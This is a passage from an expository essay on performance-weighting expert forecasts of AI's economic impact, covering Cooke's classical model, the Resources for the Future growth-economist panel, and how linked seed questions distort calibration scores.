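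Performance weighting in risk analysis has some of the same advantages. An expert can answer ten or twenty varied seed questions in a day instead of waiting five years to build a record. The classical model also rewards calibration. Economists may differ more in calibration than in the accuracy of their best guesses, since members of the US survey differ persistently in how confident they are.

### Do weights matter more for AI?

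Shifting weight from one forecaster to another changes the combined forecast by the weight shifted times the gap between their forecasts. Priya's and Tom's forecasts typically differ by about 0.7 points, so shifting 0.4 of the weight between them changes the combined forecast by only about 0.3 points.

Most economists' forecasts for 2030 are about as close together as Priya's and Tom's. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists' average growth forecasts for the same AI scenario had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The survey's four groups had almost identical median forecasts, so even reweighting the groups heavily would hardly change the combined forecast.

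The gaps are much larger for AI's own contribution to growth. Giving nine-tenths of the weight to Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year and the rest to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 produces a combined estimate of 0.13, while reversing the weights produces 0.62. Raising Victor's weight from one-tenth to nine-tenths in a linear pool with Nora would raise the pool's probability of growth above 10% from 5% to 45%.

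Wide disagreement between forecasters would make weighting more valuable if the disagreement came from differences in skill. For example, one forecaster's errors might be three times as large as the other's, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the two sets of errors.

| | Priya and Tom | Very unequal forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations of errors | 1 and 1.2 | 1 and 3 |
| Correlation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
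| Ideal weight on the better forecaster | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Reduction in error from ideal weights, compared with an equal split | 4% | 41% |
| Past forecasts needed before estimated weights beat an equal split | 13 | 3 |

With forecasters this unequal, even a very short track record would be worth using. So the fact that weights have failed in ordinary growth forecasting is only limited evidence against using them for AI.

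However, the calculation assumes that the past forecasts were about the same quantity as the new one. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI's effect on growth in the 2040s, so any weights would have to come from other questions. If skill on those questions had nothing to do with skill on AI, the weights would be arbitrary. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors are unrelated, giving one of them nine-tenths of the weight would make the combined error 28% larger than an equal split would. The same weights would increase the error by less than 4% if the forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.8, as Priya's and Tom's do.

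Weighting forecasts by their closeness to the consensus, as Su and colleagues do, is also riskier for forecasts about AI. Like trimming, it would reduce the influence of a smaller camp of forecasters whether or not that camp was right.

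## What happened when growth economists were scored this way?

In 2019 and 2020, Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, used the classical model to score a panel of growth economists. Ten economists forecast income per head in rich countries as far ahead as 2300, and nine of them also answered eleven seed questions. The panel included Daron Acemoglu, Charles Jones, Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, who now disagree about AI. Acemoglu's formula gives a very small gain, while Jones expects weak links to hold back a large gain. Brynjolfsson is known for his optimism about digital technology's effect on productivity, and Gordon for his doubts.

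The institute wanted the forecasts for climate policy. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The gas stays in the air for centuries, so the estimate depends partly on how rich people will be in 2200 and 2300. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Social Cost of Carbon* that the US National Academies had advised against relying only on statistical models of past growth over such long periods and recommended formal expert elicitation. Roger Cooke was a member of the team.

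### The interviews

The organisers planned to interview about fifteen economists, whom other economists had nominated, and ten took part. Each interview lasted about two hours by video, for a fee of $1,250. It had three parts:

1. **Practice.** The economist answered four questions, such as how fast Saudi Arabia's economy grew from 1980 to 2017, and then saw the answers. The organisers wanted to make the experts more aware of overconfidence before the test began.
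2. **Seed questions.** The economist gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for eleven quantities, without looking anything up.
3. **Target questions.** The economist gave a 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentile for GDP per head in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Experts could consult outside sources for this part, and they explained their reasons as they went.

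Nine of the ten economists agreed to answer the seed questions, which suggests that prominent economists will accept scoring if the scores are anonymous. The institute published the panelists' names but not who gave which answers, so nobody outside the team can use the scores to choose between Acemoglu's view of AI and Jones's.

### The seed questions

The experts received some related figures with most of the questions, as Rennert and colleagues show in their appendix.

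| Subject | Quantities to estimate | Figures supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Average yearly GDP growth from 1980 to 2017 in China, South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa | World average of 2.86% |
| Variability of growth | Mean absolute deviation of yearly growth in the same three places | None |
| Forecast errors | Average size of CBO's errors in five-year forecasts of US growth, 1992–2011 | 1.08 points for its forecasts two years ahead |
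| Cost of starting a business in 2018, as a share of income per head | Average for low-income countries and average for high-income countries | World average of 23.88% |
| Days needed to enforce a contract in court in 2018 | Average for low-income countries and average for high-income countries | World average of 648 |

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between each year's growth and the average for the whole period. If a country's growth alternated between 2% and 6%, its average would be 4% and its mean absolute deviation would be 2 percentage points.

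These questions are a good test of whether growth economists know how uncertain they are about growth, because they come from the right field and few people would know the exact answers. But they resemble the target questions only loosely. Ten of the eleven are about past facts and involve no forecasting, only the CBO question is about growth in a rich country, and none is about technology or productivity.

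The questions also overlap. Six of them concern the same three places, so an economist with a mistaken picture of Africa's economic history could get two answers wrong at once. But the calibration score treats each answer as separate evidence.

### What the economists expected

Most of the panel's median forecasts were for slower growth than in the past hundred years. The economists differed more in how much uncertainty they stated. Some of the widest ranges came from those who explicitly allowed for events that have never happened or have only partly happened.

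When asked what would cause high growth, the economists most often named rapid technological progress, followed by regional cooperation and advances in medicine. For low growth, they most often named climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises. Rennert and colleagues do not say how many of them had AI in mind when they mentioned technology.

The analysts fitted a flexible curve to each economist's five percentiles and averaged the curves in a linear pool, once with equal weights and once with performance weights. Performance weights gave a lower median than equal weights in all four years, though the difference had almost disappeared by 2300. Both pools were narrower and had lower medians than the projections of a statistical model by Müller, Stock and Watson.

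The 1st and 99th percentiles for average growth from 2020 to 2300 were −0.6% and 4.4% a year. At the lower rate, income per head would fall by about four-fifths over the 280 years, and at the higher rate it would grow more than 170,000-fold. The 4.4% figure is compatible with a burst of AI-driven growth, because ten years at 10%, with 2% in every other year, would raise the 280-year average only from 2% to 2.3%. The same burst would raise the 2020–2050 average to 4.6%.

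The forecasts for 2050 therefore bear most directly on AI, but they had little influence on the final projections. The team combined the survey with the statistical model and raised the survey's weight steadily from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, which gave it a weight of 12% for 2050 and 41% for 2100. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* later used the projections to estimate the damage from carbon emissions.

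Rennert and colleagues also dropped one economist's forecasts, which included events that would end global civilisation. They say such events were outside the survey's scope and distorted the combined forecast. Dropping the forecasts was reasonable for climate regulation, which assumes that people will be alive to benefit from it. It would be harder to justify in a survey about AI, because some AI researchers consider catastrophe one of the main possibilities.

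### The scores

Six of the nine economists had a calibration score above 0.05, the level below which statisticians usually reject a hypothesis. In the 49 risk-analysis studies, only about a quarter of the experts scored that high. The team weighted the six economists by their scores and gave the other three zero weight.

The fourth column of the table shows the patterns inferred from the experts' calibration scores, which is possible because eleven true values can fall into the four bins in only a limited number of ways. For two of the experts, two different patterns produce the same rounded score.

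| | Calibration score | Information score | True values inside the 90% ranges, out of 11 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.706 | 0.673 | 10 | 30.0% |
| Expert 2 | 0.399 | 0.829 | 8 | 20.9% |
| Expert 3 | 0.008 | 0.894 | 6 or 8 | 0 |
| Expert 4 | 0.197 | 0.659 | 11 | 8.2% |
| Expert 5 | 0.215 | 1.094 | 9 | 14.8% |
| Expert 6 | 0.327 | 1.131 | 8 | 23.3% |
| Expert 7 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 10 | 2.8% |
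| Expert 8 | 0.018 | 1.087 | 6 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.0003 | 0.727 | 4 or 6 | 0 |
| **Performance-weighted pool** | **0.492** | **0.457** | **11** | |
| **Equally weighted pool** | **0.370** | **0.266** | **11** | |

The six experts who passed gave ranges that contained 56 of 66 true values, or 85%, close to the intended 90%. They did much better than the US survey panel, whose members were right far less often than they expected. But the tasks differed, since the panel forecast next year's growth and the six estimated past growth in South Asia. The seed test is also lenient, because badly overconfident experts often pass when there are so few questions.

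Small differences in the six experts' answers had large effects on their scores. Expert 4's ranges contained all eleven true values, but Expert 4 scored only 0.197 because eight of those values fell on the same side of the middle estimates. Expert 2 scored 0.399 despite giving ranges that missed three true values.

The 90% ranges of both pools contained all eleven true values. In the performance-weighted pool, six true values fell on one side of the median and five on the other. In the equally weighted pool, the split was seven and four. That shift of one true value accounts for the whole difference between their scores of 0.492 and 0.370. Rennert and colleagues regard the difference between a score of 0.4 and one of 0.5 as unimportant.

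Performance weighting made a typical range about a fifth narrower. This estimate uses the formula for the information score and assumes that the range sits in the middle of the plausible interval, with the median at its centre. A score of 0.266 then corresponds to a range covering about 57% of the interval, and a score of 0.457 to one covering about 45%. Rennert and colleagues' rule of thumb is that halving the score roughly doubles the width of a 90% range, but this exaggerates the difference at scores this low.

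Multiplying calibration by information gives 0.225 for the performance-weighted pool and 0.098 for the equally weighted one. The ratio of 2.3 is smaller than the 3.4 in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, probably because so many of these economists did well. Both ratios are in-sample.

### Why the team did not trust the best expert alone

Expert 1's product of 0.475 was more than twice that of the performance-weighted pool. The analysts searched for the cut-off with the best score, and it gave expert 1 all the weight and the other eight none, so the best-scoring forecast of growth over the next three centuries would have been one person's opinion.

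The team chose the 5% cut-off instead because it made the combined forecast more stable. They removed each expert in turn and measured how far the forecast moved, using the same kind of relative information as the information score. With the 5% cut-off, removing one expert moved the forecast by between 0.003 and 0.106. If the team had relied on expert 1, removing that expert would have moved the forecast by 0.56, about as far as the experts' own forecasts were from the equally weighted pool.

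The analysts also rescored the pool with each seed question removed in turn. Its calibration score was 0.47 or 0.55 every time, which with ten questions means that every remaining true value was still inside the pool's range, so no single question determined the result. This check was not an out-of-sample test, because the analysts did not score the pool on the removed question.

### Were some of the economists really better?

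Rennert and colleagues also tested the random expert hypothesis, using the same scrambling method as Cooke and colleagues. If some experts are consistently better calibrated than others, the real panel should have a higher average score, a wider spread of scores, a higher best score and a lower worst score than the scrambled panels. A result counts as significant only if it is more extreme than those of 95% of the scrambled panels.

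| | Real panel | Scrambled panels that were less extreme |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibration score** | | |
| Average | 0.23 | 14.1% |
| Standard deviation | 0.23 | 30.5% |
| Best | 0.71 | 35.9% |
| Worst | 0.0003 | 91.2% |
| **Information score** | | |
| Standard deviation | 0.27 | 100% |
| Highest | 1.14 | 95.7% |
| Lowest | 0.30 | 100% |

No result for calibration reaches 95%. The real panel's average was lower than that of 86% of the scrambled panels, whereas in most of the risk-analysis studies the real panel did better than the typical scrambled one.

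The team reports the worst score inconsistently. In the text they write that all 1,000 scrambled panels had a worst score above 0.0003, but their table gives 91.2%. If the text is correct, at least one economist scored worse than luck would explain. That would resemble what D'Agostino and colleagues found in the US survey, where the worst forecasters stood out and the rest looked much alike. If the table is correct, the test showed no significant sign of lasting differences in calibration.

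Rennert and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that the economists' performance differed by chance. Their results justify this conclusion for information but not for calibration. The economists differed consistently in how wide their ranges were, but narrower ranges are better only when the forecaster is well calibrated.

The test weakens the case for these particular weights, although with nine experts and eleven questions it could easily have missed real differences in skill. Expert 1 received more than ten times the weight of expert 7, partly because expert 7 gave much wider ranges. The rest of the difference comes from their calibration scores of 0.706 and 0.154, and two equally calibrated people could easily get scores that far apart by chance. Giving equal weights to the six who passed would have been just as defensible.

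The institute ran a second panel in 2021, in which ten specialists forecast greenhouse gas emissions. Five scored above 0.05. The worst calibration score was lower than the worst score in 98% of the scrambled panels, which is better evidence that some experts were consistently poor. Weighting still changed little. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.615 on calibration and 0.308 on information, compared with 0.638 and 0.238 for the equally weighted pool.

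### A similar survey without a test

Economists had already made long-run growth forecasts without seed questions. In 2013, *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, a set of slides on how to design such a survey, listed only one known earlier survey, which William Nordhaus had sent to seven economists in 1995 and never published. One lesson was that experts may prefer to think about growth rates instead of income levels. Resources for the Future later gave its panel a spreadsheet that converted one into the other and urged the economists to consider the levels, much as Moll and Imas recommend.

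Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimated median growth in world income per head at 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. According to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*, they surveyed 16 economists and used a statistical model of past growth. Both methods showed more uncertainty than most climate models assumed.

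The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) shows the individual forecasts of the first eleven economists to reply. Each gave a 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentile for growth, and the team fitted a bell curve to each person's answers. The averages of these curves ranged from 0.6% to 4.3% a year, and their standard deviations from 0.17 to 2.16 percentage points.

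The team then averaged the economists' percentiles (quantile averaging) and fitted a bell curve with a mean of 2.29% and a standard deviation of 1.15 points. A linear pool of the same eleven curves would have nearly the same mean but a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The chance of growth above 4% a year would be about 12% in the linear pool, compared with 7% in the team's combined curve.

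Nearly half of the 12% comes from one economist, whose curve is centred on 4.3%. Another gave a standard deviation of 0.17, which implies a 90% range of about 2.1% to 2.6% for average growth over ninety years. That looks far too narrow, given that forecasts of American growth over five years typically miss by 0.8 points. Seed questions could have shown whether either economist was also badly calibrated on quantities with known answers. The survey instead asked the economists to rate their own expertise, and a simple average gave these two the same weight as everyone else.

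Comparing the two surveys does not show which forecast was better, because one covered the whole world, the other covered rich countries, and the outcomes are decades away. Resources for the Future could check that its combined ranges contained the true answers to eleven questions, but Christensen and colleagues had no such check on their experts.

### A forecast that came due: food prices after Brexit

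Economic forecasts made with the classical model seldom reach their target dates soon enough for anyone to check them. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, by the statistician Martine Barons and Willy Aspinall of the volcano panel, contains an exception. In July 2018, ten experts forecast how much food prices would change by June 2020 if Britain left the European Union on 29 March 2019.

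The panel was hard to recruit. The organisers invited 43 people, then 67, then 81, and each time only six could spare the three days. Two of the last six withdrew, and academic volunteers filled the remaining places. The final panel included Barons and three other members of her university's statistics department, so it was less independent than the panel of growth economists.

The experts gave a lowest plausible, a best and a highest plausible estimate for each of ten types of food, and the analysts treated these as 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The analysts weighted the answers using seed questions about past food prices, then combined the ten foods into one basket. To do this, they had to supply the correlations between food prices, such as 0.75 between fruit and vegetables. Assuming that the prices were independent would probably have made the basket's range too narrow, since price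 increases for some foods would tend to offset falls for others.

| Change in the price of the food basket by June 2020 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit with a deal, with trade much as before | −3% | +6% | +17% |
| Brexit without a deal | +1% | +23% | +52% |

Neither scenario happened on time. Britain left on 31 January 2020 but kept the EU's trading rules until the end of that year, so no change in trading terms had taken effect by June 2020. Food prices rose by only about 2 or 3% over the period, according to official figures. Both ranges contain that figure, but the panel made them for events that had not occurred, so the outcome can't show whether the panel was well calibrated or whether the weights helped.

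Moving the deadline does not solve the problem. A new trade agreement took effect in January 2021, with zero tariffs on most goods but new customs checks. This outcome was between the panel's two scenarios. Food prices rose by about 6% in the year to March 2022, close to the panel's median for a deal, and by about 19% in the year to March 2023, above its range for a deal. But by then the pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the prices of energy, fertiliser and grain. Food prices also rose steeply in EU countries.

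The organisers had told the experts to consider everything that could move food prices, so their ranges should have allowed for shocks like these. In 2018 the panel could hardly have predicted a pandemic or a war, but it could have looked at how far prices had moved before. Vegetable prices, for example, had risen 27% between 2006 and 2008, more than the panel's 95th percentile of 20% for vegetables after a deal.

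Conditional forecasts about AI could be just as hard to score. If AI progress by 2030 falls between the moderate and rapid scenarios in Karger and colleagues' survey, or matches the rapid scenario in software but not in robotics, it will be unclear which scenario's growth forecasts to compare with the outcome.

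## Which seed questions could test forecasters of AI's effects?

The growth economists who took Resources for the Future's test in 2019 and 2020 answered no seed questions about technology or productivity, so a panel on AI would need a new set. Agencies, researchers and companies publish new figures on AI almost every week, so questions should be easy to find. It is harder to find questions that give separate evidence, because one event, such as a recession or a collapse in AI investment, could push most of the answers the same way.

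### What a good seed question needs

A seed question should be close in subject to the target question. In the Great Lakes study, the seeds were real figures for 2006, such as spending on sport fishing. For many of the targets, the experts estimated what the same figures would have been if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. An economist who estimates AI's effect on growth must likewise compare the real economy with one that nobody will observe. Colson and Cooke also favor close questions because officials who doubt that skill on the seeds carries over to the targets will reject the weights.

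A study of language models gives a rough idea of how much it matters that seed questions resemble the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) treats seven models as a panel and weights them by the probability they put on the right answers to seed questions from exams. It scores the combined forecast by log loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. On the harder of two exams, the loss was 0.636 with equal weights, 0.583 with weights from seeds in all subjects, and 0.558 with weights from seeds in the target's subject. About two-thirds of the gain came from weighting the models by test performance at all, and the rest from matching the subject. Human experts may differ, and exam subjects are much closer to each other than past statistics are to the economy of 2050.

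Experts should know enough to reason about a seed question without already knowing the answer, and the answer must be beyond dispute. "How widely do American firms use open-source AI models?" would be a poor seed because the answer depends on the data source. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of the businesses in one company's data use the platforms for such models, while other platforms, which serve heavy users, show large recent gains. The organisers should name the data series, the date and the release, since agencies often revise their figures.

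Lastly, the experts must not be able to look up the answer. A search engine or a language model can find most published statistics in seconds, so organisers who use published figures need to watch the experts answer, in a workshop or by video. Unpublished figures are harder to look up, but some experts may have inside knowledge. About half of the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey worked at AI companies, and people at such companies may know about an unreleased model or a planned data centre.

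### Four sources of questions

**Official figures not yet published.** Agencies usually publish a figure weeks or months after the period it covers, so organisers can ask experts to estimate it before it comes out. They could ask about firms' use of AI, spending on data centres or growth in output per hour. These figures are precise, and the answers would arrive soon. Questions about revisions to productivity figures would also test whether experts know how unreliable the first estimates are, which matters when people cite one good quarter as evidence of AI's effect. But none of these figures isolates AI's effect, so a good score shows that an expert understands the economy around AI rather than AI's contribution to it.

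**Unpublished workplace experiments.** Researchers run trials that give an AI tool to some workers and not to others. The results are the closest available evidence on the savings term in Acemoglu's formula, and they can surprise experts. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Economists and AI researchers had forecast that they would be almost 40% faster. Organisers could find such trials in the American Economic Association's registry, where many researchers record their plans before they have results. The researchers would need to promise to share their results whatever they were, because otherwise organisers might get answers only from trials with striking findings.

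Among the sources of seed questions, only the history of earlier technologies covers decades, as the target questions do. "How long did electricity take to raise productivity?" is a poor seed question because the answer depends on the starting date and most growth economists know the standard account. Colson and Cooke suggest analysing unusual subgroups of existing data. For example, an economist who knows the general history of factory electrification probably doesn't know the figure for cotton mills in a particular year. Somebody has to supervise the test, because experts could look up the published answers.

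**Forecasts that resolve within months** test forecasting itself, and nobody can look up the answers in advance. The organisers have to wait for the results, but they can collect the target forecasts in the meantime and calculate the weights later. The short horizon is a bigger drawback. The US survey panel's ranges for growth were too narrow only for forecasts more than a year ahead, so an expert could pass a six-month test and still be overconfident about 2030.

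### Ten sample questions

The table gives ten examples for a panel that meets in January 2027. The last column gives a guess at which camp might do better. Nora, who expects growth of 2.5%, represents the camp that expects slow effects, and Victor, who expects 10%, represents the camp that expects fast ones.

| | Question | Source of the answer | Who might do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What share of US firms will report using AI in the last survey period of March 2027? | Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Nora's camp, which pays more attention to slow adoption |
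| 2 | How much will private firms spend on building data centres in February 2027, at an annual rate? | Census Bureau, monthly construction spending | Victor's camp, which follows the industry's plans |
| 3 | By how many points will the first revision change growth in US output per hour for the last quarter of 2026? | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Neither camp, but people who work with official data |
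| 4 | How fast did TFP grow in US private nonfarm business in 2026? | Bureau of Labor Statistics, annual productivity release | Nora's camp if the recent pickup fades, Victor's if it strengthens |
| 5 | In a named trial, how much did an AI assistant change the number of cases that customer-service staff closed per hour? | The researchers who ran the trial | Victor's camp, if current tools do much better than those of 2023 |
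| 6 | What share of the staff who received that assistant still used it every week after six months? | The same researchers | Nora's camp |
| 7 | What share of the horsepower in US cotton mills came from electric motors in 1919? | US Census of Manufactures | Nora's camp, which relies more on economic history |
| 8 | How fast did TFP grow in Dutch retailing, on average, from 1996 to 2005? | EU KLEMS, a database on European industries | Nora's camp, which includes more productivity specialists |
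| 9 | On 30 June 2027, how long will the longest software tasks be that a public AI model completes half the time? | METR | Victor's camp, especially people at AI companies |
| 10 | By what percentage will US employment in computer systems design change from December 2026 to June 2027? | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly payroll figures | Nora's camp if firms adjust slowly, Victor's if AI replaces programmers |

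Some of these questions need more work. METR may change its test before June, so the organisers would have to choose a fallback in advance. For question 10, they should use the first published figure, because the bureau revises its payroll data.

Knowing a subject well raises a camp's scores only if its members are also well calibrated, but the choice of questions could still favour one camp. If all ten were like question 9, Victor's camp would probably get most of the weight, and the other camp would have good reason to object. The organisers could ask each camp to propose half the questions and let everybody challenge the list before the test begins.

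### When many questions have one cause

A recession beginning in February 2027 could push the answers to questions 1, 2 and 10 below nearly every expert's range, because fewer firms would start using AI, data-centre projects would stall and software companies would cut jobs. More questions of the same type would add little. Carollo and colleagues found that memory chip and software prices had risen and that data-centre investment had surged. Questions on these three trends would not be independent tests, because the same AI boom is behind them all.

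The calibration score treats every seed as separate evidence, so it can fail a perfectly calibrated expert when seeds are closely linked. Suppose the true values of ten seeds always fall in the same bin as one another. If the expert's pattern is 0-10-0-0, the relative information is ln(1/0.45), or 0.80, so 2N × I is 16 and the score is about 0.001. The other middle bin gives the same score and the outer bins give much lower ones, so the expert would fail every time.

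Calleo worked out how to measure less extreme cases. The method starts from the expert's surprises, meaning how high or low each true value falls in the expert's own distribution. If surprises on different seeds tend to go the same way, the shares of true values in the four bins vary more from one test to another than they would for unrelated seeds. The *design effect* measures how much more:

design effect = ⅓ × [N Var(s₁)/p₁ + N Var(s₂)/p₂ + N Var(s₃)/p₃ + N Var(s₄)/p₄]

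Here N is the number of seeds, p₁ to p₄ are the stated probabilities, and Var(s₁) is the variance of the share of true values that would fall in a perfectly calibrated expert's first bin. With independent seeds, N Var(s₁) is p₁(1 − p₁), so the first term is 1 − p₁. The four terms then add up to 3, and the design effect is 1. In the extreme example above, the design effect is 10.

Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective number of seeds*, the number of independent questions that would provide the same information. In the extreme example, the ten linked questions provide as much information as one independent question.

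### Twenty questions worth eleven

Calleo applied this to an earlier study in which six experts answered 20 seed questions on oil and economic growth. Nine were growth rates for one leading economy, the OECD and the world in each of three periods. Six were shares of oil demand or imports in the same periods, and five were different countries' oil reserves.

Calleo classified each seed by type of quantity, region and period, and assumed that seeds sharing more of these have more similar surprises. In the fitted model, the surprises of two seeds have a correlation of about 0.36 if the seeds differ in one respect (for example, OECD growth in the 1990s and in 2002–08), 0.13 if they differ in two, and 0.05 if they differ in all three. These correlations give a design effect of 1.83, so the 20 seeds provided about as much information as 11 independent ones.

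The estimate of 11 effective seeds is uncertain because there is only one set of true values to compare with the experts' answers. If growth is higher than every expert's middle estimate on all six questions, either one surprise raised all six values or the experts share a bias, and we can't tell which from their answers. Calleo had to limit how far the correlations could extend, and the estimate reached that limit. Other reasonable assumptions gave between 7.8 and 13.6 effective seeds. Calleo suggests using outside information, such as past values of the same quantities, which economists often have.

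To correct the calibration score, the analyst divides 2N × I by the design effect before looking up the p-value. In the oil and growth study, the ordinary method gave all the weight to one expert, whose score was only 0.011. A more exact version of the correction raised that score to 0.107, while the other five experts' scores stayed below 0.02.

The correction would also help expert B, whose four bins held 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the ten true values. The table uses the design effect from the oil and growth study.

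| | Expert A (1-4-4-1) | Expert B (3-2-2-3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2N × I | 0.89 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| 2N × I divided by 1.83 | 0.49 | 8.20 |
| Corrected calibration score | 0.92 | 0.042 |
| Weight before the correction | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Weight after the correction | 88% | 12% |

B would still narrowly fail a cut-off of 0.05. But a design effect of 1.83 is probably too high for B, because it comes from 20 seeds, and the design effect is smaller with fewer seeds. Ten seeds linked as closely would have a design effect of about 1.4, which would give B a score of 0.013. If the eleven seeds in the growth economists' test had a design effect of 1.4, one of the three economists who received no weight would have passed the 5% cut-off.

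Software for the classical model has long included this adjustment as the "power of the test", which Aspinall's team used on Montserrat to make the experts' weights more equal. A power of one third equals a design effect of three. Until now, analysts have had no statistical reason to choose one power over another, so they could pick whichever gave the weights they liked. Calleo's formula bases the choice on the links between the seed questions.

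Most bad scores stay bad after a correction for links between seed questions. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies. Without the correction, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05, and a design effect of 2 lowered that to 53%. The same design effect moved more than 5% of the weight between experts in 44% of the studies, but it changed which expert had the most weight in only 9%.

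### Why more questions may not help

Adding seeds normally makes a test more reliable, but adding linked seeds can make it less fair. Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how often they scored below 0.05, which should happen about 5% of the time. On an imaginary map of questions, the correlation between surprises falls to about 0.3 for seeds a fifth of the map's width apart in the moderately linked case, and three-tenths apart in the strongly linked case.

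| Number of seeds | Independent | Moderately linked | Strongly linked | Strongly linked, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 40.3% | 57.1% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 62.3% | 68.4% | 8.9% |

With 100 strongly linked seed questions, the ordinary score would reject two-thirds of perfect experts. The correction prevents most of these rejections, but it also passes more bad experts. With 30 moderately linked seeds, an expert whose ranges are only 65% as wide as they should be fails 72% of the time on the ordinary score and 34% of the time on the corrected one. Those 30 seeds provide about as much information as 14 independent ones, which is too few to catch every such expert.

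Calleo also found that correlation between seeds limits how much adding more of them can help. If the correlation between the surprises on any two seeds is at least ρ, the design effect is at least 1 + 0.27(N − 1)ρ, so the effective number of seeds cannot exceed about 3.7 ÷ ρ, however large N is. With a ρ of 0.25, that limit is about fifteen, and ten seeds are worth at most about six independent ones, twenty at most about nine and a hundred at most about thirteen.

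Linked seeds are especially risky for a panel that has split into two camps. A surprise that affects all the experts equally lowers all their scores, and the better ones usually still stay ahead. But Nora's and Victor's camps disagree about how fast AI is changing the economy, which is also what links the seeds. If AI investment keeps growing quickly for six months, the true values for most of the linked questions could fall inside Victor's ranges and above Nora's. If it collapses, the reverse could happen. Either way, one event would decide most of the weights, although it might have little to do with growth in the 2040s.

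Experts who understand the common cause also have an advantage, because they have already allowed for part of it and so their surprises are less alike. In one of Calleo's simulations with strongly linked seed questions, about a quarter of the perfectly calibrated experts with no special information scored below 0.05. The correction cut that proportion to 9%.

### Do the weights still work?

Combined forecasts can still be good when good experts score badly. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them biased or overconfident, weighted the experts using 20 seed questions, and tested the combined forecasts on 40 new questions. Calleo scored the forecasts with the quantile score, which penalises each percentile according to its distance from the true value. The table shows the combined forecast's score as a share of the score under equal weights, so values below 1 are improvements.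 The ranges cover two panels and three degrees of linkage between the seed questions.

| Weights | Quantile score relative to equal weights |
|---|---|
| Inclusive (every expert gets some weight) | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Inclusive, with corrected calibration scores | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Optimised cut-off | 0.94 to 1.01 |
| Optimised cut-off, with corrected calibration scores | 0.95 to 1.01 |

Fixed, inclusive weights beat equal weights by 14% to 19%, while weights with an optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights. Optimising the cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, so the forecast lost most of the benefit of averaging. This is a strong reason not to optimise the cut-off for a panel on AI, where those one or two experts could easily come from the same camp.

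The correction made the forecasts slightly worse. The ordinary score penalizes every expert too much, but most of those it penalized most in these panels were badly calibrated. Calleo therefore recommends the correction mainly for interpreting scores and setting cut-offs. The simulation also assumes that experts are equally skilled on the seed and target questions, so it can't show how well the weights would work if skill on AI seeds did not carry over to the targets.

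Linked seeds also weaken some of the earlier evidence for performance weighting. Researchers usually test the weights by splitting the seeds at random. If one surprise affects seeds in both halves, an expert who happened to be right about it will do well in both, which looks like lasting skill. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds in the same half. On an AI panel, for example, the analyst could set the weights on the adoption and investment questions and test them on the questions about earlier technologies.

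### How many questions are enough?

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, called the number of seed questions needed an unanswered question. In Cooke's study-by-study breakdown of their cross-validation test, performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies, and the product of calibration and information was about 2.5 times as high on average.

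Performance weights did better even when they were based on only a few seeds, although the experts' scores on those few did not predict their scores on the rest. In four newer studies, Cooke tried weights based on one or two seeds and compared them with equal weights on all the seeds. Performance weights beat equal weights in 92% of the trials in a study of Asian carp, 87% in one on obesity and 65% in one on ice sheets. They won only 38% in a study of fistulas (abnormal connections between organs or vessels), where all eight experts were poorly calibrated and one could score well by luck on a question or two. A short test is therefore riskiest when nobody on the panel is well calibrated.

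Longer tests give more reliable weights. Colson and Cooke found that experts' weights varied widely until the analysts used about 70% of the seeds to set them. Performance weighting's lead over equal weighting began to grow only after they used more than half. In Cooke's simulations, the badly overconfident expert beat a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time on ten independent seeds and 24% of the time on five. If ten AI questions provide only as much information as five independent ones, the chance of such a mistake is closer to 24% than 14%.

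The best remedy is to spread the questions over unrelated subjects. The table uses Calleo's formula to show how much this helps. It assumes that surprises are uncorrelated between subjects and have a correlation of 0.36 within a subject, the same as for the most similar seeds in the oil and growth study.

| | Effective number from 10 seeds | Effective number from 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All on one subject | 4.6 | 5.7 |
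| Spread as evenly as possible over four subjects | 8.3 | 13.1 |

Ten seed questions spread across four subjects are a better test than twenty on one subject. The gain would be smaller in practice, because few economic subjects are completely unrelated. But cotton mills in 1919, Dutch retailing around 2000 and a revision to American productivity figures have little to do with each other or with next year's data-centre spending. That is a good reason to include historical questions, even though their answers are easier to look up.

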